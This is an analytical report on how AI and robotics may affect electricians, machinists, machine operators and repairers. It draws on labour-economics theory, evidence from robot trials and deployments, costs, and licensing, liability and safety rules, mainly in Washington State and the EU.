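| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
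|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

They explain the contrast by assuming that each worker must be able to do all of an occupation's remaining tasks, so only people who can do the hardest one can enter. When automation removes easy tasks, the remaining job is more specialised, fewer people qualify and pay rises. When it removes the hardest tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

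Autor and Thompson found this pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured a task's difficulty by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. This measure is crude, but it predicts pay. They also found that occupations with a net loss of tasks tended to shrink. The number of tasks thus affects how much labour employers want, and the difficulty of those tasks affects how many people can do the work.

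Employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand for bookkeeping stopped growing as it got cheaper, as happened with cloth. Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative explanation, so the evidence from accounting clerks doesn't prove the theory on its own.

Suppose a new machine tool sets itself up by aligning the blank, choosing the cutters and correcting for wear. Setup is a large part of what a machinist trains for. A machine operator could do the remaining loading, watching and measuring after shorter training, so the theory predicts that more people will be able to do the job and that pay will fall. If a robot arm takes over the loading instead, the machinist keeps the harder work, so fewer people should qualify and pay should rise. The job could lose the same number of hours and get the same exposure score in both cases.

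Firms can also change how they divide tasks among jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that automation can leave a top job intact while eliminating the less expert job that included the automated task. In a shop where machinists set up the machines and operators load them, a loading robot would eliminate the operators' jobs but not the machinists'. This is a good reason to expect skilled trades and machine operation to fare differently, even where their exposure scores are close.

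The repairer's case is less clear. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) split the O\*NET task "diagnose and repair heating systems" into diagnosis, which they describe as mentally complex but purely digital, and repair, which they describe as mentally simple but dependent on handling objects in unpredictable surroundings. If AI does the diagnosis, the repairer may lose the part of the job that took longest to learn. Neil Thompson described a similar case to MIT Sloan, that of taxi drivers, whose wages fell and whose numbers grew after satellite navigation took away the value of knowing local streets.

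But someone has to open the unit and take the readings before the diagnosis becomes purely digital. A mentally simple repair, such as brazing a pipe in a cramped cellar, can also take years of practice. If AI finds nine faults in ten, the employer still has to send someone who can find the tenth, so the entry requirement stays the same. The repairer's pay might even rise, because the remaining faults are the hard ones. The taxi driver's outcome becomes likely only if the employer trusts the AI with nearly every fault.

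MIT Sloan gives an electrician using an AI troubleshooting tool as an example of "pro-worker AI", which makes workers more capable instead of replacing them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are more cautious in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish five kinds of technological change and regard only the creation of new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. A tool that guides a newcomer using lessons from thousands of past jobs could easily fall under another of the five, "expertise-leveling". The newcomer and the customer would gain, but an electrician with twenty years of experience might not.

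### Why low exposure is no guarantee

A tile setter whose tasks no machine can do still loses work when people stop building. AI could contribute to such a fall in demand without automating any of the trade's tasks. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which each firm automates without considering that displaced workers spend less. Their lower spending reduces sales across the economy, including at businesses that use no AI. The effect is smaller when tasks depend on each other, because firms then automate less, but it doesn't disappear.

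This result is theoretical, and spending could also shift towards the trades. Hampole and colleagues find that firms adopting AI became more productive and needed more labour, which offset much of the loss in exposed occupations. If those firms' owners and workers spend their extra income on new kitchens, for example, the building trades would get more work.

Displaced workers may also crowd into jobs that AI does not directly affect. In the model by Autor and Thompson, people with more expertise can take jobs that need less, but not the reverse. They cite earlier research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which workers displaced from routine jobs mainly pushed down the pay of less-educated workers. This crowding would probably reach labourers, drivers and machine operators first, because people can enter those jobs quickly. These jobs have some of the lowest language-model exposure scores, but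 their workers could lose pay because of AI without using it or competing with it directly.

Electricians have more protection because expertise is largely specific to an occupation, and a displaced accountant can't wire a panel. The several years of training required would delay the competition but not prevent it. If office careers look worse, more school-leavers may apply for apprenticeships, and the trade would have more qualified workers a few years later.

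### When the last bottleneck goes

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that this is only one possible outcome and that it depends partly on demand. A worker who does only a tenth of the work on each order can complete ten times as many orders, so everyone stays employed only if customers buy ten times as much. Demand for cotton cloth did grow that much, but at its average nineteenth-century pace a tenfold rise took about 50 years.

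Employment in the invented electrician's trade could fall even with much smaller savings. At an elasticity of 2, a 10% cut in hours raised employment slightly. If AI and robots together cut the hours by 50%, the same calculation gives a 30% lower price, 60% more orders and 20% fewer electricians (0.50 × 1.60 = 0.80). The price falls by a smaller percentage than the hours because the cost of cable and breakers doesn't change.

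When machines can do the whole job, customers buying more of the product no longer creates work for the occupation. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over operators' work and sharply reduced demand for them, with software that only files an economist's expenses. Such a narrow tool frees time for other work and can raise demand for the occupation.

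If machines can do nine tasks in ten and the tenth still needs a person, theory predicts that employment may hold up and pay may even rise. Both can happen until machines can do the tenth task too, and the reliability thresholds that Demirer and colleagues describe suggest that the change could then be sudden. Years of stable employment in highly exposed jobs are therefore weak evidence about what happens once machines can do every task, and they are not a good reason to dismiss exposure scores.

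The timing is hard to predict, even for the whole economy. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. If all industries automated as fast as the computer industry has, this would happen around 2060. If automation continued at its broad historical pace, growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. Both simulations extrapolate from past automation, so faster progress in AI or robotics would bring the dates forward.

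When assessing a single occupation, it helps to count the remaining barriers to automation. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga distinguish the difficulty of the thinking, the difficulty of the physical work and the rules on who may do it. They expect AI to overcome the mental barrier fastest and the rules to change slowest. A machine operator on a production line may be needed only to load parts and clear jams, and one robot that did both reliably could let the plant run an unstaffed night shift. An electrician has to reach the cable, handle it, work out what is wrong and often hold a licence, so a robot that solved one of these problems would leave the others. A high robotics score is therefore more worrying for the operator than for the electrician, even though construction jobs score slightly higher on average than production jobs.

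## Robot trials and deployments in trade and factory work

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split the task "diagnose and repair heating systems" into a digital part, the diagnosis, and a physical part, the repair. They grade physical difficulty on five levels. The diagnosis is on the lowest level, and the repair is on the second-highest, called unstructured manipulation. The level below that, structured manipulation, covers handling objects in a workspace that engineers could design entirely around the job. Loading parts into a machine tool is usually structured manipulation.

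One group of forecasters estimates that structured manipulation takes up 16.2% of US working time and unstructured manipulation 19.5%. They expect robots to do some valuable unstructured tasks at commercial scale between 2029 and 2033, and to do such work widely between 2033 and 2038.

AI can change a trade before robots are able to do its physical work. One of the two researchers fixed household plumbing problems without calling a plumber, using photographs and Claude's advice to diagnose the problems and guide the repairs. This is a single anecdote, probably about easy repairs, but it suggests that tradespeople could lose some simple jobs as customers do the work themselves.

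### Rewiring a circuit and loading a lathe

An electrician who rewires one circuit in an old house first cuts the power and checks that the wires are dead. The old cable runs behind plaster and under floorboards, so the electrician has to open up the walls and floors without doing more damage than necessary. There may be no drawings, and a previous owner may have hidden a junction box behind a cupboard.

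Next, the electrician runs the new cable. Cable bends, twists and snags on timber, and the electrician can feel whether it is sliding or stuck. Pulling too hard can damage the insulation. At each end, the electrician strips the wires, fits them into terminals and tightens the screws enough to hold, then runs the tests. If the cable jams or a test fails, the electrician has to work out why and may have to find another route.

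A robot that loads a lathe in a fixed cell avoids nearly all of this. Engineers bolt it down within reach of the machine and choose a gripper to fit the rigid metal blanks, which arrive at a known position. A sensor can confirm that each blank is in place. If something jams, the robot can stop and signal for help, and one person may be able to look after several cells.

Small error rates also matter more in wiring. If a circuit has 40 connections and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it would get all 40 right on only 67% of jobs. At 99.9% per connection, the figure rises to 96%. This assumes that errors are independent and go uncorrected, so a robot that could test and correct its work would do much better.

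### What autonomous robots do reliably

Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robotics for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*, rating the best available robot of any shape for each of 14 concrete tasks. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots now in use, which follow fixed scripts or a remote operator. The table covers the five industrial tasks.

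| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% accurate over one hour, four times slower than a worker |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Significant limits in lab | No robot has tried the full task |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | Usually three to five times slower than a person, often unreliable |
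| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions the planks and a person drives the screws |

The cable results are the closest to an electrician's work. One system inserted four types of connector with 100% success, but it took 27 seconds for each, and the connectors were rigid. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Robots can therefore handle some flexible cables, but a battery pack on a production line presumably arrives in much the same position each time, with its sockets in view. The computer case is harder because it is cramped and hides part of the work, and an old wall is more cramped and hides more of it.

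Rivière and Denain regard transfer, a robot's ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining, as the main bottleneck. For example, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence can unlock a door, but it turns the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it was trained on that lock. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that the success rates of today's general robot models drop by 20% to 50% in truly unfamiliar situations. This drop matters less in factories, which can keep the setting the same, than for electricians, whose setting changes with every customer.

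Speed is a smaller problem, according to Rivière and Denain. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. The longer day makes up for only part of the difference, because a robot working 20 hours matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower. A robot that is four times slower does five hours' worth of human work in a day, and one that is ten times slower does two. A robot in an occupied house also couldn't work through the night.

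Robots that mainly move around are much more advanced than robots that handle objects. Thousands of autonomous trucks haul material in remote mines. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course while crossing a room, but not while picking up a glass. This difference helps explain why some machine operators, especially those who mostly drive, may face machines that can do their work sooner than repairers do.

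### Language models in control of robots

A language model that can diagnose a faulty boiler might also be able to direct a robot to repair it. Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve language models from several companies could control robot arms, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, mostly in simulation.

| Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
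| Moving an arm directly | 40 simulated kitchen tasks, 200 trials per model | 0% to 5.5% success |
| Moving the arm with a pointer that reports distances | 10 of those tasks, 50 trials per model | One leading model rose from 6% to 32% |
| Supervising a trained arm controller on familiar tasks | The same 40 tasks, 200 trials per model | Far better than direct control, but worse than the controller alone |
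| Supervising the controller on new tasks | 3 simulated tasks, 36 trials per model | The controller alone failed all three; only one model solved a significant portion |
| Getting a humanoid up from the floor | Simulation | No model succeeded |
| Steering a robot dog | 11 simulated navigation tasks | Best average score 54 out of 100 |
| Walking a loop of office corridors | Real robot dog, informal trials | Every model failed |

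In the direct tests, the language model used camera images and force readings to choose each arm movement in tasks such as "put the plate on the stove". In the supervised tests, a separate neural network proposed the movements, and the language model could accept, change or replace each one.

This supervision hurt performance on familiar tasks, where Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, overrode the controller too often. The same model's interventions helped on the three new tasks, which the controller handled poorly. Repair work involves many situations the controller was not trained for, so the result on new tasks is more relevant, but it is also less certain because there were only 36 trials per model.

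In the simulated tests of legged robots, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model computed its next action, so slow responses didn't count against the models. They did this because direct control in real time would need about 83 commands a second, and the models produce fewer than one. They didn't pause the simulator for the arm because it can stay still without falling over.

The models controlling the real robot dog made errors that would be dangerous on a building site. One detected a small rubbish bin but classed it as out of the way and walked the robot into it. The bin caught on a leg, and the robot dragged it for a couple of metres. Another model steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door. Newer models in the study generally did better than older ones, though the gains were uneven. Anthropic published these tests in July 2026, so they do not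 cover models released since.

### Robots at work in factories and warehouses

A video of a robot doing a task, a trial in a customer's building and paid daily operation provide very different levels of evidence. Humanoid robots have reached paid operation, but in a narrow range of work. New Market Pitch, which sells market research, reports in its *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage crates for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract.

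Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give figures for two other sites. Digit completes 98% of its tasks at Amazon. At a BMW plant, robots from the company Figure loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 operating hours, or 72 an hour, and placed more than 99% of them accurately. Loading parts is a large part of some machine operators' jobs, so this is direct evidence that a general-purpose robot can do such work in a prepared place. It is little evidence that a robot could do the work of the machinist who sets up the press or the repairer who fixes it.

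Specialised robots are also in commercial use. DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, according to Rivière and Denain. Towels are hard for robots to handle because they are limp, but they vary little. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles a far wider range of goods at close to human speed. It works in a zone without people and signals for help when it can't handle an item.

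Some of the largest robot deployments in the news are still plans. In November 2026, GXO and the robot maker Apptronik announced a plan to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids over four years. The rollout depends on trials that begin in 2027 and on meeting productivity and safety targets, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The two companies have worked together since 2024, so the first scaled deployment will come at least three years after they started. Tesla has started producing its Optimus humanoid in California and could ship to customers in 2027, according to Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026).

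Humanoid shipment figures don't measure factory use, because they also count robots that do other work, such as greeting visitors. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research count of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, up 45%. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth.

Remote control can also make a robot look more capable than it is. Rivière and Denain judged that a widely seen household robot did not appear to be acting autonomously when it watered plants. Another company's cleaning robots worked full shifts in offices, but people had to take over remotely in many unusual cases. The effect on employment depends on how many robots each remote operator handles. Having one operator for ten robots could save a great deal of labour, but having one for each robot saves none, although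 the job may move to a place with lower wages.

### Construction machines

Building sites are harder for robots than factories because the site keeps changing. *Transforming Construction*, from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, cites shifting site conditions and project phases as reasons safety will be more difficult there. Thibault (2026) reports in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that for years the most successful site robots were small machines that repeated one task. Investors are now putting money into larger ones. SoftBank backed Gravis Robotics, a company that automates excavators, in a $200 million deal.

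The trade magazine Contractor (2026) reports a survey by the research firm BuiltWorlds in which contractors' use of site robots more than doubled in 2026. Most sites could still have no robots if use was low before the increase.

Excavation is the clearest case of a machine working without its operator. Bedrock Robotics fits its equipment to existing excavators, and the company told Obando (2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*) that these now dig with no operator on infrastructure projects for contractors including Sundt and Zachry. Excavators are similar to the pile drivers and dredgers that rank near the top in robot exposure scores. Mistakes also matter less in digging loose earth than in connecting wires, because the next scoop can correct a poor one.

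Drywall finishing takes more skill. Origin's OG-1 robot applies joint compound, sands the wall and primes it. Origin's chief executive told Koetsier (2026), in *This Robot Finishes Drywall 3X Faster Than Humans*, that the robot works three times as fast as a human crew over a full shift, including set-up and maintenance. It can reportedly start on an unfamiliar site without retraining. If independent tests confirmed this, it would show that the robot can transfer its skills to new sites.

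The robot can reduce the labour needed even though a crew member still operates it and keeps it supplied. If a two-person crew needs three days to finish a floor, the job takes six days of labour. If the robot and one operator could finish it in one day, the finishers' hours would drop by five-sixths. The speed claim comes from a company that has just raised $20 million, and finishing is only one part of drywall work.

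The machines closest to an electrician's job are less advanced:

- **Solar installation.** The contractor MasTec will use machines from the start-up Gritt across its solar sites, according to Thibault (2026), in *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*. A solar farm repeats the same panels and frames over a large open area, which makes it one of the easier outdoor settings to automate.
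- **Ceiling drilling.** McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* describes pilots in which simple robots drill ceilings for electrical, plumbing and mechanical systems. Others tie or place steel reinforcement.
- **Cable pulling.** Start-ups are developing humanoids to pull wire through conduit and work beside electricians, according to The Safety Mag's *Humanoid robots slowly stepping onto jobsites*. The article relies on an investor in humanoid robots, who nevertheless describes the field as early.

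In the electrical trade magazine article *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Construction?*, Kuehner-Hebert (2025) similarly expected contractors to wait at least a few more years for practical humanoids on building sites. The machines described here take over single steps, mostly in new construction, where the walls are still open and drawings exist, and none of them finds faults or rewires old houses.

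### Prefabrication

Contractors can also automate trade work by moving it to places that suit machines. McKinsey finds that most construction automation is in off-site factories that make walls, floors and beams, rather than on building sites. If a factory installs the wiring in a wall panel before delivery, the panel can lie flat on a bench at the same height every time, with nothing hidden. A robot can handle the cable much more easily there than in a finished house.

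Prefabrication can therefore open more electrical work to automation without any improvement in robots. It may also shift some of that work from electricians on site to factory workers with shorter training, even if no robot is used. It suits hotels or apartment blocks with many identical rooms. It can't help with a fault in an existing building, so an electrician who wires new blocks is probably more exposed than one who repairs old houses.

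### Cost as a separate limit

A robot that does a job reliably can still cost too much. In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues studied tasks that computer vision could take over, such as visual inspection. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that only 23% of the exposed tasks were economically worth automating, because employers would have had to pay for cameras, custom hardware and installation. Even if the AI systems had been free, employers would have automated only 49% of the tasks, because the work was spread across so many workplaces.

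Those estimates are now old, and they cover visual tasks rather than physical handling. In Anthropic's more recent study of physical work, the September 2026 robot study described in an earlier section, robots were cheaper than people for just 0.3% of job tasks. The two figures can't show a trend because they cover different technologies. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga argue that the 23% should not apply to purely digital tasks, which need no new hardware. For a heating repairer, AI diagnosis could therefore pay for itself long before a repair robot does.

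Moving crates is one of the few jobs where a humanoid may already be competitive. The robot Digit costs an estimated $10 to $12 an hour to operate at Amazon, compared with $30 for a worker. By Jones and Tonetti's rule of output per dollar, Digit is cheaper only if it takes less than 2.5 to 3 times as long as a person to do the same work. Most of the robots that Rivière and Denain reviewed would be too slow, even at Digit's low hourly cost.

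Prices for the robots themselves vary widely. Rivière and Denain list a small humanoid from Unitree at $13,500 and Figure's at $130,000. They estimate that Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads boxes from containers, costs $300,000 to $500,000. The cheapest humanoid costs less than many vans, so a contractor's main expense would probably be getting it to do useful work.

A factory can spread that expense more easily. If preparing a robot for one job costs $100,000, including engineering, grippers and testing, that adds $1 to each of 100,000 identical parts but $2,000 to each of 50 similar wiring jobs, before counting the robot's price or anyone's wages. A small machine shop that makes parts in batches of 20 has much the same problem as the electrician, which gives its machinists some protection that workers on a mass-production line lack.

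### The case for faster progress

Robot developers hope to remove much of this preparation cost with foundation models, which are large neural networks that learn general skills from broad data and are then adapted to particular jobs. If one model could load any part into any lathe after a short demonstration, a few hours of a worker's time might replace the $100,000 in preparation. Small shops would gain the most, since they can't justify custom automation.

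There is some evidence that general robot models can be adapted to individual tasks. The Toyota Research Institute compared a general model adapted to each task with models trained for only one task. Rivière and Denain report that the general model did at least as well on nearly all tasks, across 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Physical Intelligence used very little new data, fewer than nine hours for most tasks in a set of household challenges, but average reliability was only about 52%.

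In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the person who devised those challenges says he was surprised that robots could do them at all, having "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key to require a sense of force, but the robot did it without one after learning from video of more demonstrations. Force control may likewise be less of a barrier in trade work than it looks, although freeing a seized bolt of unknown age is still harder than turning a key the robot has practised with.

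Robots are also getting better at working in unfamiliar settings. In September 2026 Figure tested its robots in 30 homes that were new to them, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. This is encouraging because Figure can collect more of that data. According to its *Project Go-Big*, Figure has also trained a robot to navigate homes using only video of people, without robot demonstrations. If that method worked for hand skills, recordings of electricians could replace much of the costly robot training.

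Still, Figure ran the test itself, and a robot that fails at 44% of household chores is far from ready for electrical work. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a much worse result in April from Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field. The robots and tasks may differ, so the gap between the two failure rates doesn't measure five months of progress.

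Language models could also make robots cheaper to set up. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a trial in which eight employees, none of them robotics experts, had to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude finished its tasks in about half the time, and only that team came close to making the robot fetch a ball on its own. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate. Ilie, Freeman and Troy described a second phase in *Project Fetch* (June 2026), and Benzinga quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the newest models still had trouble moving the ball precisely. Language models may therefore help factories program robots well before the models can do the handling themselves, and that help would lower the cost of automating an operator's job.

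### Evidence that the limit is falling

Higher sales or a more impressive video would not settle the matter, and neither would a high score on a public robot test alone. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that testing real robots is expensive, partly because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. It also reports that some teams took advantage of a volunteer-run comparison by signing up to assess robots and then not completing the assessments.

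A convincing test for the skilled trades would send robots into several dozen old buildings that the robots' developers had never seen. Each robot would have to replace a circuit or repair a heating system from start to finish, and an independent inspector would judge the result. The testers would include all remote help and engineer visits in the cost. Success on 95% of jobs, at a lower total cost than an electrician's, would be strong evidence that the protection described here was disappearing. Even 60% would be remarkable today, if the robots could recognise the jobs they couldn't do and leave them safely for a person.

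An earlier sign would be a smaller drop in robots' success rates when they move to unfamiliar settings. If the rates fell by only two or three points in a new building, instead of 20% to 50%, the same robot could move from job to job without new training. The test for machine operators' work is easier to run. A small shop would give a robot a part it had never handled, have the shop's staff set it up in an afternoon, and leave it to run overnight. If many ordinary shops could do that at a profit, operators' jobs would be at risk even if robots still couldn't rewire a house.

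## Licences, codes and liability

Even if a robot could rewire a house as well as an electrician, someone would still need the legal right to take on the job. Exposure scores leave out this requirement. The rules differ between US states, and Washington is a useful example because its law is detailed and it publishes figures on its inspections.

### One rewiring job in Washington State

Under the Washington State Legislature's *Electricians and Electrical Installations* (2023), a firm needs an electrical contractor licence even to advertise or bid for work such as rewiring one circuit in a house. It must also name a master electrician or certified administrator, who is responsible for making sure that its electrical work follows the rules and can't fill that role for a second contractor. If that person leaves, the firm usually has 90 days to find a replacement before its licence becomes void.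 An unlicensed firm risks fines and can't sue a customer who refuses to pay.

The people who do the wiring need their own certificates. Journey-level electricians, who are qualified for general electrical work, usually have to complete an 8,000-hour apprenticeship (about four years full-time) and 96 hours of classes, and pass the state exam. A specialist in residential wiring can qualify after 4,000 hours.

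Trainees may work only under supervision, and an electrician must normally be on the same site for at least 75% of the day. The law allows one trainee per electrician for journey-level work and two for specialties such as residential wiring.

Before starting, the firm has to buy a permit. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries requires the buyer to be the contractor or owner who will do the work, so a licensed firm can't buy a permit for a job someone else will do. The work must follow the National Electrical Code, a set of installation rules that states adopt, often with changes. Washington uses the 2023 edition and will switch to the 2026 edition on 31 December 2026.

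Nobody may close the wall over the new cable until an inspector has approved it. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2026), inspectors completed 82% of inspections within 24 hours of the request in the year to June 2026. The wait is short, but it limits how much time faster work can save. If a robot ran the cable in an hour instead of a day, the family might still have to wait until the next morning for the plasterer.

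Replacing a circuit breaker, switch or socket with a similar one normally needs no permit, but a contractor still has to send someone with a certificate.

Queensland, Australia, is stricter in that householders need a licence even to wire their own homes. Its detailed rules also expire unless the government renews them. A new regulation replaced the 2013 one after a review and industry consultation, according to Master Electricians Australia's *Remade Electrical Safety Regulation 2026 to Commence 1 September 2026*.

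### Who is liable for a fire

If faulty wiring starts a fire, the inspector's approval doesn't protect the contractor. Under Washington's electrical law, liability stays with whoever did the defective work or owned, controlled or used the defective equipment, and the state isn't liable for having approved it. Every contractor must post a bond that customers can claim against, but it covers only $4,000, and the customer has to sue within a year of the work being finished. A family that lost its house would depend on insurance or the contractor's own money.

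These rules give contractors a reason to keep an electrician on the job even if a robot does most of the wiring. If the robot leaves a terminal loose, the firm that used it can't escape a claim by pointing to the permit or inspection. The firm might try to recover the money from the robot's maker, but the outcome would be hard to predict. Earnest, Trout and colleagues, in *Robotics and automation safety risks in construction*, describe liability and insurance arrangements for people and robots working together on building sites as underdeveloped. An insurer with no claims history for wiring robots would probably charge more, or insist that a person test every connection.

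### Fewer hours under the same licence

Licensing rules restrict who may do electrical work without setting how many hours a job must take. A contractor could use AI for estimates, drill ceilings with a robot and buy walls with the wiring already in place, and so need fewer electricians even if every site still had one.

The limit on trainees may even encourage this. Suppose two journey-level electricians and two trainees are wiring an office. The contractor can't add a third trainee without a third electrician. The limit applies to "noncertified individuals", so a robot that pulls cable would presumably not count towards it. However, legislators probably had only people in mind, and the state could decide otherwise. If the robot replaced both trainees, the crew would fall from four people to two without breaking the rule.

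The losses would then fall first on people trying to enter the trade. Trainees need thousands of supervised hours to qualify, and they get some of those hours by pulling cable and drilling holes. The number of certified electricians might not fall for several years. By then, fewer people would be ready to replace those who retire.

### Where the protection ends

The same electrical skills have much less legal protection inside a factory. This table shows how Washington's electrical law treats different people.

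| Person and work | Needs a certificate? | Needs an inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's electrician rewiring a customer's house | Yes | Yes |
| Owner wiring a home they intend to keep | No | Usually |
| Factory employee wiring on the employer's premises | No | Usually |
| Manufacturer's technician repairing parts inside its own industrial machine | No | No |
| Operator running a lathe | Not covered | Not covered |

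A factory's repairer is exempt from needing a certificate to install a new circuit for the employer, but would need one to do the same work for a customer. The exemption doesn't apply to new buildings that the owner intends to sell or rent out. Manufacturers' technicians gained a separate exemption in 2020, which covers components inside the machine but not the building's wiring or the connections between machines.

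Plumbers are in much the same position as electricians. Washington certifies them separately, and certified plumbers may also do the small amount of wiring needed to replace a household appliance.

Machinists and most machine operators have no comparable licence anywhere in the United States, though some operators, such as crane operators on building sites, need certification. A factory owner who buys a robot to load a lathe doesn't need anyone with a machinist's certificate to take responsibility for the parts. If the robot is safe, reliable and cheap enough, the owner can cut the operator's job, subject to any union agreement.

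A high exposure score therefore indicates automation risk more directly for machinists and machine operators than for electricians, whose licences would delay their replacement. Industrial repairers are closer to machinists in this respect, even when they do electrical work every day.

### Workplace rules for machines

Factory safety rules mostly protect people from machines and don't reserve work for a trade. Under US federal workplace rules, only a "qualified person", someone with the right training and demonstrated skills, may work on live electrical parts. The employer can train and assess that person without a state exam. Before repairing a machine that could start unexpectedly, workers must also isolate it from its energy sources and lock the controls, which is called lockout.

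Lockout can make automation more attractive. When a serious jam forces a person to enter a robot's cell, production stops while they lock out the power, clear the jam and restart the line. A machine that clears its own jams avoids this stop because nobody has to enter the cell.

Robot safety standards have a similar effect. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and covers both the robot and the workplace around it. It is easier to meet in a fenced cell that people rarely enter than on a site where several trades work side by side. The usual emergency response is to cut a robot's power, but a two-legged robot without power can fall on someone nearby. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright.

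The hazards of automation on building sites are already clear. Earnest and colleagues, two of whom work at NIOSH, reviewed 104 research articles and 33 industry and government reports from 2015 to 2025. Robots that install building parts can hit workers or have electrical faults. Demolition robots and automated heavy equipment can crush or electrocute people, and a drone can distract someone working at height and cause a fall. Across all the technologies, the most common risks were mechanical ones and psychosocial ones such as stress and fear of losing one's job.

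Earnest and colleagues also cite studies that counted 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017 and 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022. Of the 77 accidents, 54 involved stationary robots, which mainly caused finger amputations and broken bones, and 23 involved mobile robots, which broke legs and feet. This suggests that a robot moving around a site creates different risks from one bolted to a factory floor. Nobody divided the counts by the hours that robots worked, so they don't show whether robots are more dangerous than the work they replace. According to the review, permit and compliance procedures for construction robots also vary between states and cities, which causes delays and discourages trials.

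### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) lists autonomous mobile machinery and AI among the new risks the regulation is meant to address. Machines that reach the EU market before that date must meet the old directive.

The EU has already amended the regulation to deal with AI. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a machine with AI in its safety system could have fallen under both this regulation and the EU's AI Act. Since July 2026 the EU has planned to add the technical requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, so that manufacturers don't face two separate assessments. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to do so.

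Few machines may be affected at first. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland, where the regulation also applies, reproduces a UK government memorandum that sets out two conditions for "high-risk" machinery:

- The AI has a safety function, or its failure could endanger people or property.
- The machine is on the regulation's list of products that need an outside assessment, including those whose makers can avoid one by following recognised standards.

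If a robot loads a lathe, AI that stops its arm when a person approaches would meet the first condition, but AI that only plans a faster loading sequence normally would not. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions now, though more will as AI spreads.

Manufacturers are more concerned about the rest of the regulation. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (January 2026) warned that companies might interpret and apply some requirements differently because they have to align with other new EU laws. This uncertainty could delay new machines. But the regulation controls which machines manufacturers can sell, and it doesn't require a factory that buys an approved robot to keep the operator.

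### How quickly the rules change

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect legal barriers to fall more slowly than technical ones. Recent changes in Washington and Oklahoma only partly support this. The dates below come from the law, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Electrical Laws & Rules* and the State of Oklahoma's *National Electrical Code Adoptions*.

| Change | Start | In effect | Time |
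|---|---|---|---|
| Washington drops a temperature restriction on some common cables | Notice, May 2025 | December 2025 | 7 months |
| Washington sets rules for certifying installers of vehicle chargers | Notice, August 2025 | Planned for November 2026 | 15 months |
| Washington adopts the 2026 electrical code | Notice, May 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| Oklahoma adopts the 2017 electrical code | 2017 edition | September 2021 | About 4 years |
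| Washington makes apprenticeship the standard route for new electricians | Law passed in 2018 | July 2023 | 5 years |

The quickest change loosened a restriction on a familiar material. Changes to who may do the work took longer, and both of those in the table added requirements. The charger rules, for example, put into effect a law requiring special training certification to install or maintain vehicle chargers on public projects. At least in this case, a new technology led to a new credential for its installers. Delays can also shrink, as in Oklahoma, which adopted the 2023 code in September 2023.

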